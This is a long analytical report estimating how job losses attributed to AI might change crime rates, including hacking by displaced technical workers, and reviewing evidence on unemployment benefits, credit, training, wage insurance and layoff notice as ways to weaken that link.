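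The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to a summary of the firm's figures on the Chinese news site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In all of 2025, they blamed AI for 54,836 cuts, less than 5% of the total.

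Some of this increase may come from a change in the reasons employers give for job cuts. The count relies on those stated reasons, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out, and a company that overhired or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

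The drop in total cuts supports her less than it seems to. More than half of it came from government cuts, which fell by 92%, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794, probably for reasons that have little to do with AI. Cuts by technology companies rose by 16% to 178,450. The count could also be too low, since a company that stops replacing people who leave has no cuts to announce.

Job cuts attributed to AI are spreading beyond technology companies. Employers blamed AI for 28% of all job cuts in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, of the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI too. Some of these cuts will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

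Even if AI caused all 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on it, they would amount to only about one for every 1,200 people in the American labour force. The labour force averaged 170.8 million people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

### Layoffs and jobs that never open up

The best evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so they found no sign of widespread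 displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower in 2026 than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. That doesn't rule out AI layoffs, which could be too few to show up in the averages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

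It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, but by 9 points after the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may be hurting young graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it can do what they learned at university. Some of the difference in trends also began before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers.

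Someone laid off after several years may have severance pay and can usually claim unemployment insurance. A person who has never had a job normally gets neither, because American unemployment benefits depend on past earnings. In 2025, about 770,000 unemployed Americans, more than a tenth of the total, had no previous work experience, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. Many presumably live with parents who can support them.

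People who miss out on an exposed job may still find other work. Total employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in exposed ones. A graduate who hoped to write software may be working in a hospital or a warehouse, which may be disappointing and badly paid but still provides a wage.

For young people looking for a first job, the closest precedent is leaving school in a recession. American men who left school when unemployment was five percentage points above normal were 5.5% more likely to go to prison over the next two decades. If AI made a first job as hard to find as a two-point rise in unemployment does, and the effect were proportional, the increase would be about 2%.

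Even that estimate is probably too high for graduates, since the American effect came mainly from men who had dropped out of high school. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in the ADP data for jobs that do not require a degree and for workers aged 18 to 21, although the result for the younger workers is less reliable because the sample is smaller. Those groups include more of the kind of people whom earlier recessions pushed towards crime.

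### How these workers differ from those in past studies

| | Workers in the layoff studies | Workers whom AI seems to affect | Likely effect on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly 20 to 50; at least 30 in Denmark | Mainly 22 to 25 | More |
| Sex | Men only | Women more exposed on average | Less |
| Education | About ten years of schooling in Brazil | Many graduates | Less |
| Time in the job | At least two years in Norway and three in Denmark | None for people looking for a first job | More |
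| Savings and severance | Very little for recent recruits in Brazil | Unknown, and probably very uneven | Unclear |
| Prospects of similar work | Good in Norway, poor in Brazil | Good for experienced staff, worse for beginners | Less for the experienced, more for beginners |
| Cost of a conviction | Loss of a mostly modest wage | Possible loss of a profession | Less, while the profession still hires |

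Sex and education probably matter most for the number of offenders, because both are closely related to how often people offend before any job loss. Men account for 86% of Danish convictions, so women's rate is about a sixth of men's. If job loss raised both rates by the same percentage, a displaced group that was half women would produce about 40% fewer extra offenders than an all-male group of the same size. The difference would be smaller for programmers, because about 74% of the 6.4 million people in computer and mathematical jobs are men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

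Age, however, is a reason to expect a larger effect on crime. The Brazilian men whose offending rose most after losing a job were 29 years old on average and had held it for just over a year, a profile much closer to that of a junior programmer than a senior one.

Savings are the most important unknown, because shortage of money is the best-supported explanation for theft after layoffs, and these employment figures don't include savings. A senior engineer who has earned a high salary for ten years could live for a long time without work, unless they have a large mortgage and no savings. Federal law does not require employers to pay severance, so even long-serving employees may leave without it.

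A conviction could end a professional's career, which should deter crime as long as there is a career to go back to.

### A million people lose their jobs

The simplest projection multiplies the number of displaced workers by the increase in each worker's chance of offending:

extra offenders in a year = displaced workers × increase in the yearly chance of offending

If a million men lost their jobs, the increase of 0.12 percentage points found in Brazil would mean 1,200 more people prosecuted a year. Denmark's 0.52 points would mean 5,200 more offenders. American studies of local areas suggest larger numbers, partly because they also count crimes by relatives, neighbours and other workers.

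| Evidence | What it counts | Extra per year for each million who lose work |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in Brazil | Men prosecuted | 1,200 |
| Layoffs in Norway | Men charged | 3,800 |
| Layoffs in Denmark | Men who offended and were later convicted | 5,200 |
| Robots in American counties | Arrests for property crime | 5,300 to 16,700 |
| Factory layoffs in American counties | Crimes known to the police | 225,000 |

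The last figure comes from Rollins's unfinished paper, in which counties had about 18 extra crimes a year for every 80 people laid off. It counts crimes rather than offenders and may include the effects of other local problems, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

The individual estimates are uncertain too. Correcting the Brazilian figure for court cases with missing names would roughly double it, to 2,400. The Danish figure's margin of error runs from almost zero to about 10,000. The Norwegian and Danish figures apply to the first year after the layoff, while Brazil's is an average over four years.

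All three would probably overstate the effect on professionals, who offend less to begin with. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 0.2% of professionals would commit a recorded crime in an ordinary year. If job loss raised that rate by 25%, a million displaced professionals would include 500 extra offenders.

AI layoffs so far number well below a million. If all 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026 had fallen on men who responded like the displaced Danes, there would be about 740 extra offenders, or about 170 at Brazil's rate. Either increase would be too small to detect in the crime statistics of a country as large as the United States.

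### Unemployment rises by five points

A much larger shock would affect the whole job market. If unemployment rose by five percentage points, about 8.5 million more Americans would be out of work. Property crime would rise by 20% to 30% under Lin's estimates of 4% to 6% for each point, or by about 10% under Gould and colleagues' estimate of about 2%.

The higher estimates may not hold at that scale. Even the steep rise of the dollar in the early 1980s added only about 3.6 points to unemployment in an average state over five years. Lin's data don't cover a faster and larger rise in unemployment everywhere at once. The estimates also mostly reflect job losses among factory workers.

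After 2007, American unemployment rose by about five points while property crime fell, which also fits an effect of 5% to 10% better than one of 20% to 30%. The lower range therefore seems a better guess for an ordinary slump of this size, but a slump caused by AI might be different.

These percentages compare crime with what it would have been without the job losses. If property crime was already falling by 5% a year, job losses that raised it by 10% over two years would leave it roughly flat.

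At the 2026 pace, AI is cutting far too few jobs to cause such a shock. The 142,393 cuts equal 0.08% of the labour force, so unemployment would have risen by only 0.08 percentage points if none of those people had found other work. Even Lin's highest estimate would then imply only 0.5% more property crime.

### Half a million technical workers lose their jobs

For skilled hacking the calculation needs one more step, because no study has measured the increase per displaced worker directly:

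extra suspects in a year = displaced workers × share who are suspects in an ordinary year × percentage increase

Dutch police identified 870 suspects of cyber-dependent crime in the 12 years studied by Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues, or about 73 a year. The Netherlands had about 12.8 million adults in that period, so the rate was roughly 0.57 suspects per 100,000 adults a year.

Technical workers are presumably more likely to hack than other people. If they became suspects at twenty times the national rate, 500,000 of them would include about 57 suspects in an ordinary year. Twenty times is a generous assumption, because in the later Dutch survey of young people, those who had worked in IT were about seven or eight times as likely as the others to admit a cyber-dependent offence.

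The Dutch estimates for losing an IT job ranged from a 46% fall in the odds of hacking to a 42% rise, with a central estimate of a 12% fall. None is clearly different from no effect. The table applies these estimates to the 57 suspects, then allows for hackers the police never identify.

| Effect of losing a technical job | Change in suspects | Change in offenders if police identify one in 10 | If police identify one in 100 |
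|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rises by 42% | +24 | +240 | +2,400 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking falls by 12% | −7 | −70 | −700 |
| Hacking falls by 46% | −26 | −260 | −2,600 |

Half a million people is about 8% of everyone in American computer and mathematical jobs, and nearly twice the 267,000 people from those occupations who were unemployed in March 2026. Even with a number that large, the highest estimate is only 24 additional suspects.

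The police could miss far more than 99 in every 100 hackers, but the other assumptions limit how many. If the police identified one in 1,000, the 57 ordinary suspects would represent 57,000 hackers, more than a tenth of all the workers in the example. That is very hard to believe, so either the police identify more than one in 1,000 or technical workers' rate is well below twenty times the average.

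A more serious objection is that the Dutch data end in 2012, before ransomware became a large business, and most of the suspects were probably not hacking for money. People who extort companies might respond to losing a job more like thieves do. Property offending roughly quadrupled among the displaced Danish men. The same increase among the 57 suspects would add about 170 suspects, or 17,000 offenders if the police identified one in 100. There is no evidence that job loss would increase hacking that much, but the Dutch results can't rule it out for the smaller group who hack for money.

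The number of new hackers is also a poor guide to the damage they would do. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 2,400 extra offenders carried out one attack a year like the one by Goldberg, Martin and Martino, which brought in about $1.2 million. Those 24 people would collect about $29 million a year. If one of them extorted $100 million instead, the total would be more than four times as large. Losses therefore depend mainly on whether a few exceptionally capable people turn to crime, and an average from 870 mostly ordinary suspects cannot predict that.

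The effect on cybercrime also depends on where the displaced workers live. The employment figures here are all American, and criminal groups pay too little to attract most American programmers. Layoffs might produce more hackers in countries where $2,000 a month is a good wage and the police ignore cyberattacks on foreigners, even if AI displaced fewer programmers there than in the United States.

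### What speed and permanence would change

If AI displaced many people in one occupation within a year or two, they would compete for the same vacancies, and more of them would run out of money before finding work.

Suppose that people can manage for six months on savings and benefits, and that a fifth of those still looking find a job each month. After six months, 26% (0.8⁶) are still out of work. If twice as many people compete for the same number of openings, the share who find a job each month might fall to a tenth, which would leave 53% (0.9⁶) out of work.

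| People laid off | Share of job seekers who find work each month | Still out of work after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 26,000 |
| 200,000 | 10% | 106,000 |

In this invented example, doubling the layoffs quadruples the number of people who run out of money. If crime for money comes mainly from them, a fast wave of layoffs would cause more crime than the same number spread over ten years. Estimates from single plant closures would then be too low.

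Professionals already face long job searches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 24% of managers and professionals who were unemployed in 2025 had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. Most states pay regular unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, so these people would usually have exhausted them. A wave of claims would also drain the funds states use to pay benefits.

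Many displaced professionals would take jobs for which they are overqualified, leaving some of the people who would otherwise have had those jobs out of work. An engineer who becomes a warehouse supervisor, for example, leaves one fewer opening for someone with less education. This could raise crime more than the original layoffs did. If job loss raises offending by 25%, then 100,000 displaced professionals with a baseline rate of 0.2% would include 50 extra offenders, but 100,000 less educated workers with a rate of 2% would include 500. The extra thefts might therefore come largely from people whose own jobs AI had not replaced. Rollins saw something similar after factory closures, when restaurants and hotels also lost jobs.

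If demand for a skill disappeared permanently, the effects of successive job losses on crime would also build up. The extra offending faded within about four years in Norway, where most displaced men soon found work, but not in Brazil. If a million men lost their jobs every year and each year's group responded as the Brazilians did, the extra prosecutions would rise from 1,200 in the first year to 4,800 in the fourth.

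Job loss caused by AI would also change whether workers expect to return to their occupation. A builder laid off in a recession can expect construction to pick up, which is a reason to borrow from relatives, wait and keep a clean record. A translator or junior programmer who believes the occupation is finished has no such reason. Gould and colleagues found that lasting falls in wages affected crime more than unemployment did. So far, no such fall has shown up in exposed occupations, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting how many people they employed rather than base salaries.

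## Which policies weaken the link between job loss and crime

If people steal after a layoff mainly because they run out of money, replacing part of their lost income should prevent some thefts. Evidence from Brazil and the United States mostly supports this, but results from Denmark are mixed. Researchers have usually tested how retraining, advance notice and wage insurance affect work and pay, not crime. Nobody seems to have tested whether any policy keeps laid-off engineers out of cybercrime.

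### Brazil's 16-month rule

Brazil pays three to five months of unemployment benefit to workers dismissed without cause. Someone who has claimed before can claim again only if at least 16 months separate the two dismissals. For example, a worker who claimed after being dismissed on 1 January 2010 could claim again if dismissed on 1 May 2011, but not if dismissed a week earlier.

Britto and colleagues used this rule for a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Workers who lost their second job a few days too early should be much like those who lost it a few days later, except that only the second group qualifies for benefits. In simplified form,

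chance of prosecution = a + b × (1 if eligible, 0 if not) + c × days from the cutoff

The last term allows crime to change gradually with the time between dismissals, and its slope can differ on the two sides of the cutoff. The estimated effect of eligibility is b, the jump in crime at 16 months.

The comparison would fail if employers timed dismissals to help the workers they liked. Brazilian firms bunch dismissals around the turn of the month, which puts extra people just past the cutoff even without such favoritism. Britto and colleagues kept only workers whose earlier dismissal fell between the 3rd and the 27th, which removed the bunching and left 270,880 people within 60 days of the cutoff. Workers on either side of the cutoff had faced prosecution at similar rates before they lost their jobs.

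In the first six months after the layoff, about 0.37% of workers near the cutoff were prosecuted. Eligibility for benefits lowered the rate by 0.077 percentage points, or 21%. Some eligible workers never claimed, and some ineligible ones had payments left over from their earlier claim, so eligibility raised the share receiving benefits by only 57 percentage points. Dividing 0.077 by 0.57 gives a reduction of about 0.135 points, or 37%, among workers who received benefits because of the rule. Mass layoffs raised prosecutions by 23% on average, so the benefits may have cancelled the whole increase while they lasted.

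The 21% estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 44% fall to about a 2% rise. The fall was 30% among workers under 30 and 8% among older workers, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Britto and colleagues also studied what happened when the payments ended, comparing 3.2 million people who had used up all five months of benefit with similar workers who still had jobs. Arrests of people caught in the act rose by 36% immediately after the last payment, and by 55% among younger workers. Benefits therefore seem to have delayed the extra crime rather than permanently prevented it. Over the three years after the layoff, workers on either side of the 16-month cutoff were prosecuted at nearly the same rate.

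These results suggest that job loss raises crime mainly through lack of money rather than free time, because eligible workers offended less even though they worked 39% fewer months in the first half-year and stayed unemployed 25% longer. Fear of losing the benefit can't easily explain the fall in offending, because Brazil does not stop payments when the police arrest a recipient.

The jump in crime when payments end is harder to explain, because workers knew the end date and could have saved for it. Some may have had nothing to spare, and others may have put off thinking about it. Payments that shrank gradually might prevent the jump, but the Brazilian data don't show whether they would.

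This evidence comes from people who had lost two formal jobs in roughly 16 months, so it is weak evidence about engineers with long careers. Crime prevention alone also doesn't justify the benefits. Eligible workers received an average of 2,086 reais more than ineligible ones, or about 2.7 million reais for each person kept from prosecution during those six months. The cost per crime prevented would be much lower, since most crimes never reach a court, and the money also served its intended purpose of supporting people without work.

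### Why benefits seemed to do less in Denmark

Bennett and Ouazad found that unemployment benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings on crime in Denmark. They tested this using reforms that changed how benefits were calculated from past earnings. They also found that crime was lower while people had to take part in job-search or training programmes than while they only received payments, and that it spiked when eligibility ended.

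The first and last of these findings seem to conflict, because losing benefits should not cause a spike in crime if benefits have no effect on it. Losing the payment altogether may matter much more than a small change in the amount. That would also explain much of the difference from Brazil, where Britto and colleagues mostly compared workers who received several months of benefit with workers who received nothing.

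Danes who lost their jobs also had more support available than Brazilians did. Insured workers could receive 90% of their former earnings, up to a fairly low maximum, and those whose insurance ran out could apply for means-tested social assistance. In Brazil, the main national programme for people without unemployment benefit was for extremely poor families and paid an average of 16% of the minimum wage. An extra payment probably prevents more crime when people would otherwise have almost no income.

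The Danish result may also be due to limited data, because so few displaced Danes committed property crimes that a moderate effect of benefits could easily go undetected.

Bennett and Ouazad point out in *Relationship between job displacement and crime* that crime rose after layoffs in Denmark despite generous benefits. The effect of job loss was about twice as large in the quarter of municipalities with the most unequal incomes as in the quarter with the least unequal. Cash cannot address every reason for offending after a layoff, and people may still feel distressed or resentful even when they can pay the rent.

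### More generous benefits in the United States

Two American studies found less crime where unemployment benefits were higher. Rose (2018), in *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime*, studied people with criminal records in Washington State, where the weekly benefit rises with past earnings up to a cap. If benefits reduce crime, the relationship between past earnings and later offending should change at the cap, where benefits stop rising, and it did. A 10% higher benefit was associated with about 5% less offending in the nine months after job loss.

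This method, a regression kink, tests for a change of slope instead of a sudden jump. It has the same strength as the Brazilian design, because workers just below and just above the cap should be similar. But the state's corrections department had supervised everyone in the data at some point, and fraud and embezzlement were very rare, so the result is most relevant to preventing repeat offending among poor workers.

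Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Rose describes trials in Baltimore, Texas and Georgia that gave unemployment benefits to randomly chosen people leaving prison. The payments did not reduce reoffending, but they greatly reduced work and job search. Later analysts suggested that the money had reduced crime while the extra free time had increased it by about as much. That is possible, but the trials would also have found no difference in reoffending if neither had affected crime.

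Beach and Lopresti, in *Losing by Less?*, asked whether generous benefits protected whole counties from the effects of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. They measured generosity as a state's maximum weekly benefit multiplied by the maximum number of weeks, which averaged about $8,300. Their main estimate amounts to

rise in property crime per extra $1,000 of imports per worker = 2.7% − 2.0% × G

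where G is the number of standard deviations by which a state's benefits exceeded the average. The rise disappears when G is about 1.35, or at a maximum total benefit of roughly $10,400. When the researchers divided counties into quarters by generosity instead of assuming a straight line, property crime rose by 5.4% in the least generous quarter and hardly at all in the most generous.

States with generous benefits might differ in other ways that reduce crime. Beach and Lopresti found that these states had somewhat more union members than others but similar police spending, welfare spending and dependence on manufacturing. Future import competition did not predict earlier changes in property crime, which suggests that it was not already changing differently in the exposed counties. Standard errors in this kind of study are often too small, but here they would have to be more than 50% larger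 for the main result to lose statistical significance at the usual level.

The import study is especially relevant to AI because most of the lost factory jobs did not come back. Although benefits lasted only months, they may have prevented a rise in crime measured over seven to ten years, perhaps partly because they also protected people who had not lost their jobs. Beach and Lopresti cite Di Maggio and Kermani, who found that employment and spending fell less after local economic shocks where benefits were more generous. If laid-off workers can still buy meals and haircuts, fewer cooks and hairdressers lose their jobs.

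| Place | What differed between the people or places compared | Result for crime |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Whether workers qualified for three to five months of benefit | 21% fewer prosecuted in the first six months, though the estimate is imprecise |
| Denmark | The formula linking past earnings to the benefit | No significant offset |
| Washington State | The size of the weekly benefit | About 5% less offending for a benefit 10% higher |
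| American counties | The state's maximum total benefit | Little or no rise in property crime in the most generous states |

Benefits did not reduce the effect of imports on violent crime. Ludwig and Schnepel reach a similar conclusion about American income support in general, with exceptions such as housing help for people about to become homeless and financial help for people at high risk of domestic violence.

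Beach and Lopresti estimate that savings from reduced crime offset between 11% and 28% of the cost of raising unemployment benefits. The offset would probably be smaller for well-paid professionals, because they commit fewer crimes to begin with. American benefits also replace a much smaller share of a high salary, since they typically pay about half the former wage, up to the state's maximum.

### Borrowing after a layoff

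A loan can also replace lost income for a while. Among workers in Medellín who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, arrests rose by 63% in the year of the layoff for those who had no consumer credit beforehand, and by less for those who did. But people who can get credit may be less likely to offend for other reasons, so we can't tell from this comparison whether credit made the difference.

A 2009 banking reform provided a better test. It allowed four finance companies and a retail chain to become commercial banks, and by the end of 2011 they had opened 19 branches in the city. People who lived closer to a new branch borrowed more, so the Colombian researchers used this distance to predict who had gained access to credit. Displaced workers with greater predicted access had fewer arrests, but only after the branches began to open. The effect was large enough that access to credit might cancel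 the whole rise in arrests after a layoff.

The finding is promising, but it covers only poorer households in one city, and distance from a branch predicted borrowing only moderately well. The new branches might also have brought jobs or shoppers to the surrounding streets, although the researchers found no sign that incomes nearby were already different.

Credit is also risky for people whose occupations have disappeared, because borrowing would postpone their shortage of money and add repayments. Ryan Goldberg, the security worker who joined ransomware attacks, reportedly did so to escape debt. For someone changing careers, a loan whose repayments depend on future income would be safer than ordinary consumer credit.

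### Whether keeping people busy helps

The Danish finding that crime was lower during required activities suggests that free time matters for some people. A stricter policy in Farum, a town near Copenhagen, supports this. In 1987 Farum began requiring people without unemployment insurance to work or train from the day they applied for welfare. They had to report to a private firm or a municipal workshop at 7 a.m. from Monday to Friday. Elsewhere in Denmark, such requirements usually began only after a long period without work.

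Fallesen, Geerdsen and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of active labor market policies on crime*, compared men in Farum with men in other places before and after the change. Crime fell among the men subject to the policy, mostly through fewer property offences, and increased earnings could not explain the fall. At least part of the fall came from men who continued to receive welfare, so it cannot all be due to the requirement discouraging people from claiming. Fallesen and colleagues conclude that the activities themselves reduced offending among young men, by occupying their time or by changing their habits and the people they spent time with.

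This is consistent with the Brazilian evidence, which shows that money mattered more than the extra free time but does not rule out an effect of free time. It fits less well with the evidence from Norway, where property crime after layoffs rose as much at weekends as on working days. But the Norwegian men had held steady jobs for at least two years, while the Danish welfare recipients tended to have little work experience and were more likely to have drug, alcohol or health problems. A daily timetable may have more effect on people who are not used to one.

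Required attendance would do little to prevent hacking, which people can do at night. It could also do harm if it kept an engineer from looking for a suitable job.

Comparisons between countries give some evidence that training and benefits both weaken the link. *Inside the 'Black Box' of the Nexus Between Economic Conditions and Crime* (Asllani, Goulas and Karidis, 2025) uses data on 28 European countries from 2002 to 2018. Property crime rose in downturns, but it rose less where governments spent more than the median on training and other active programmes. That median was about €173 a year for each member of the labour force, including about €51 for training. Spending on benefits also weakened the link, especially in countries with a large shadow economy, where people could top up their benefits with undeclared work.

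National averages cannot show whether the people who received help were the ones who stopped offending. Countries that spend heavily on the unemployed may also have better schools, fairer courts or different policing. Spending on benefits rises automatically when more people lose their jobs, so high spending may partly reflect a recession rather than a generous policy. Asllani and colleagues also cite a Swedish study by Öster and Agell, who found only weak evidence that labour-market programmes reduced crime.

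There is much stronger evidence for Job Corps, an American programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 vocational training, usually in residential centres. Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell reported in 2008 on a trial that randomly selected which applicants could enrol. Participants committed less crime and earned more for several years, although the earnings gains lasted only for the oldest. Ludwig and Schnepel also find good evidence that summer jobs reduce violent crime among young people, though not mainly among those who gain most financially. These programmes reach people who have never had a steady job, whom unemployment insurance leaves out. But the young people they serve are at much higher risk of arrest than a computer science graduate.

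### Retraining, wage insurance and advance notice

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, is the main American precedent for helping people whose jobs disappear permanently. It has paid for up to three years of training and extended income support during it. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse in 2022, which stopped new groups of workers from qualifying.

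Its effects on work and pay were mixed. Beach and Lopresti cite an evaluation by Schochet and co-authors, who found that participants received more training but did no better in the job market four years after losing their jobs. Hyman found larger benefits by comparing applicants assigned to lenient officials with those assigned to strict ones. Approved workers were more likely to be in the labour force and earned more at first, but the yearly gains had disappeared after ten years.

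None of these evaluations measured crime. Crime rose in the counties that Rollins studied even though some of the laid-off workers there qualified for this help, but his study cannot show how much it would have risen without the programme. Government payments made up only part of the lost income in those counties, where wages per resident fell by 3.3% and total income per resident, including those payments, fell by 0.9%.

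Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Under the trade programme, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They estimated that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

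In theory, wage insurance should reduce crime by getting people back to legal income sooner and making low-paid work more attractive, but the study did not test this. The old rules would have helped few displaced programmers, because they excluded younger workers and anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. A version for workers displaced by AI would need higher limits to help a programmer who moves into a much lower-paid profession. It would still not help people with no former wage to insure.

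Advance notice gives workers time to look for a job while they are still being paid. Federal law requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but only from private companies with at least 100 full-time employees. At least 50 people must lose their jobs at one site, and most layoffs of fewer than 500 people must also affect at least a third of the site's staff. About 98% of American establishments have fewer than 100 employees. Companies can also avoid giving notice by laying off a few dozen people at a time.

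Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, studied seven states that passed their own layoff notice laws between 2003 and 2019. The laws raised the share of displaced workers who received at least 30 days' notice by about four percentage points. Workers who got longer notice because of the laws were four to seven percentage points less likely to have a spell without work. The reduction was largest for low-skilled workers, at about nine points, and was not statistically significant for more skilled workers. Effects on later employment and earnings were uncertain.

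These figures imply a very small overall effect. If a law gives a month's notice to 40 more workers in every 1,000, and this reduces their chance of joblessness by four to seven percentage points, only two or three fewer people will spend time out of work. Malik and Rabier did not measure crime, but such a small change in joblessness is very unlikely to have a visible effect on it.

A long notice period may increase the risk that staff misuse their access to sensitive systems. Cameron Curry, the contract data analyst who tried to extort $2.5 million, began while working out his notice. Employers can give long paid notice without adding this risk by ending staff's access at the start of the notice period.

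### Keeping technical skills in legal work

The nearest precedent for mass job loss among people with dangerous skills is the collapse of the Soviet Union. Thousands of scientists who knew how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons suddenly had little or no pay. The United States and its allies feared that hostile governments would hire these scientists, so they gave them grants for civilian research to keep them at home.

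Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference.

This suggests that well-chosen support can make harmful work less attractive to specialists. But scientists who said they would consider a job abroad might never take one, and some may have hidden their real views. Western funders also chose whom to support, and may have picked people who had less reason to leave because they already had good careers and foreign contacts. Russian grants had no effect, which could mean that Western grants worked through contacts and reputation, or simply that they were larger.

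Giving such grants to programmers would be expensive because there are so many more of them. In the projection above, the highest estimate based on Dutch data was 2,400 extra hackers for every 500,000 displaced technical workers. Even if the grants stopped all of them, the government would have to pay about 208 people to prevent one from hacking. With a hypothetical grant of $20,000 per person, that comes to more than $4 million for each hacker prevented. The grants would make more sense for a small number of people with rare skills, or if recipients did useful work such as repairing flaws in widely used software.

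Hui and Zhou's analysis suggests that bug bounties could draw some hackers away from crime cheaply, but nobody appears to have measured whether they keep displaced workers out of crime. Bounties are also a poor substitute for a salary, because companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. AI has increased the competition and the number of worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounties in January 2026 after receiving too many poor AI-written submissions.

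Police advertising has better evidence, though for a different group. From late 2017 to mid-2018, the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, bought search advertisements to warn young people looking for attack-for-hire services that using one is illegal. These services knock websites offline for a small fee. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, reported that such attacks stopped growing in Britain during the campaign but kept rising in the United States.

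This is moderately good evidence because it uses recorded attacks, not just people's stated intentions. But it compares only a few countries over a short period, and something else could have held down attacks in Britain. It may also apply less to a security engineer considering extortion, who already knows that it is illegal, because many customers of these services are teenagers who want to disrupt an online game, and some may not know that they are breaking the law.

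The same agency runs Cyber Choices, which tries to steer people at risk of computer crime towards legal training and careers. Its advice and contacts could help a newcomer who has skills but no job. However, its effect is unknown, because no published study appears to have compared participants' later offending with that of similar people who did not take part. It also works mainly with young people, whom parents, teachers or the police can refer, while a laid-off 40-year-old is much less likely to be noticed by anyone who could refer them.

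Removing workers' access promptly when they leave is the cheapest of these measures and has the clearest purpose. Nobody has tested it in a trial, but several revenge attacks depended on access that still worked after the job ended. Because sabotage can begin before a worker leaves, as Davis Lu's did, companies also need to limit what one person can change without a colleague's approval. Neither precaution stops a former employee from attacking strangers.

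### Measures for people displaced by AI

Based on the evidence on crime, a good policy would start before people's savings run out, last until they find work, and also reach people who have never had a job. The policies governments enacted or proposed in 2025 and early 2026 mostly concern training and information.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to use available funds to quickly retrain people displaced by AI. It also encouraged states to train workers before they lose their jobs. In the same month Congress extended Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, to job-training courses lasting between 8 and 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. The British government announced in January 2026 that it aimed to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030.

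In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting its fund for displaced workers help people before their employers dismiss them. At the time, the fund helped only after large layoffs.

Other measures are meant to collect information on job losses from automation and AI. In March 2025, New York began asking employers who file official layoff notices whether automation had contributed to the layoffs. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report jobs that they cut or left unfilled because of AI.

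| Measure | How long it helps | How soon it helps | People seeking a first job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular American unemployment insurance | Up to 26 weeks in most states | Within weeks | Excluded |
| Retraining under the AI Action Plan | For the length of a course | Once agencies have funded courses | Not the main target |
| Pell Grants for short courses | 8 to 15 weeks | Once a suitable course is available | Included if their income is low enough |
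| Proposed change to the EU fund | For the length of the support | Before dismissal | Excluded |
| Proposed reporting law | Gives no direct help | Would speed up later decisions | Would count some jobs that never open |

Most of these measures would not give people money to live on. A short course might lead to a new job, but someone who needs money next month may be unable to finish it. In addition, the training programmes with good evidence about their effects on crime served disadvantaged young people or welfare recipients, not laid-off professionals.

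Unemployment insurance is the fastest of the measures and has the best evidence, but it may end before many professionals find work. The United States can add 13 or 20 weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high enough. AI could put many people in one occupation out of work without raising the overall rate enough to trigger the extension. A rule that also depended on how long people in an occupation had been out of work would respond better to such job losses.

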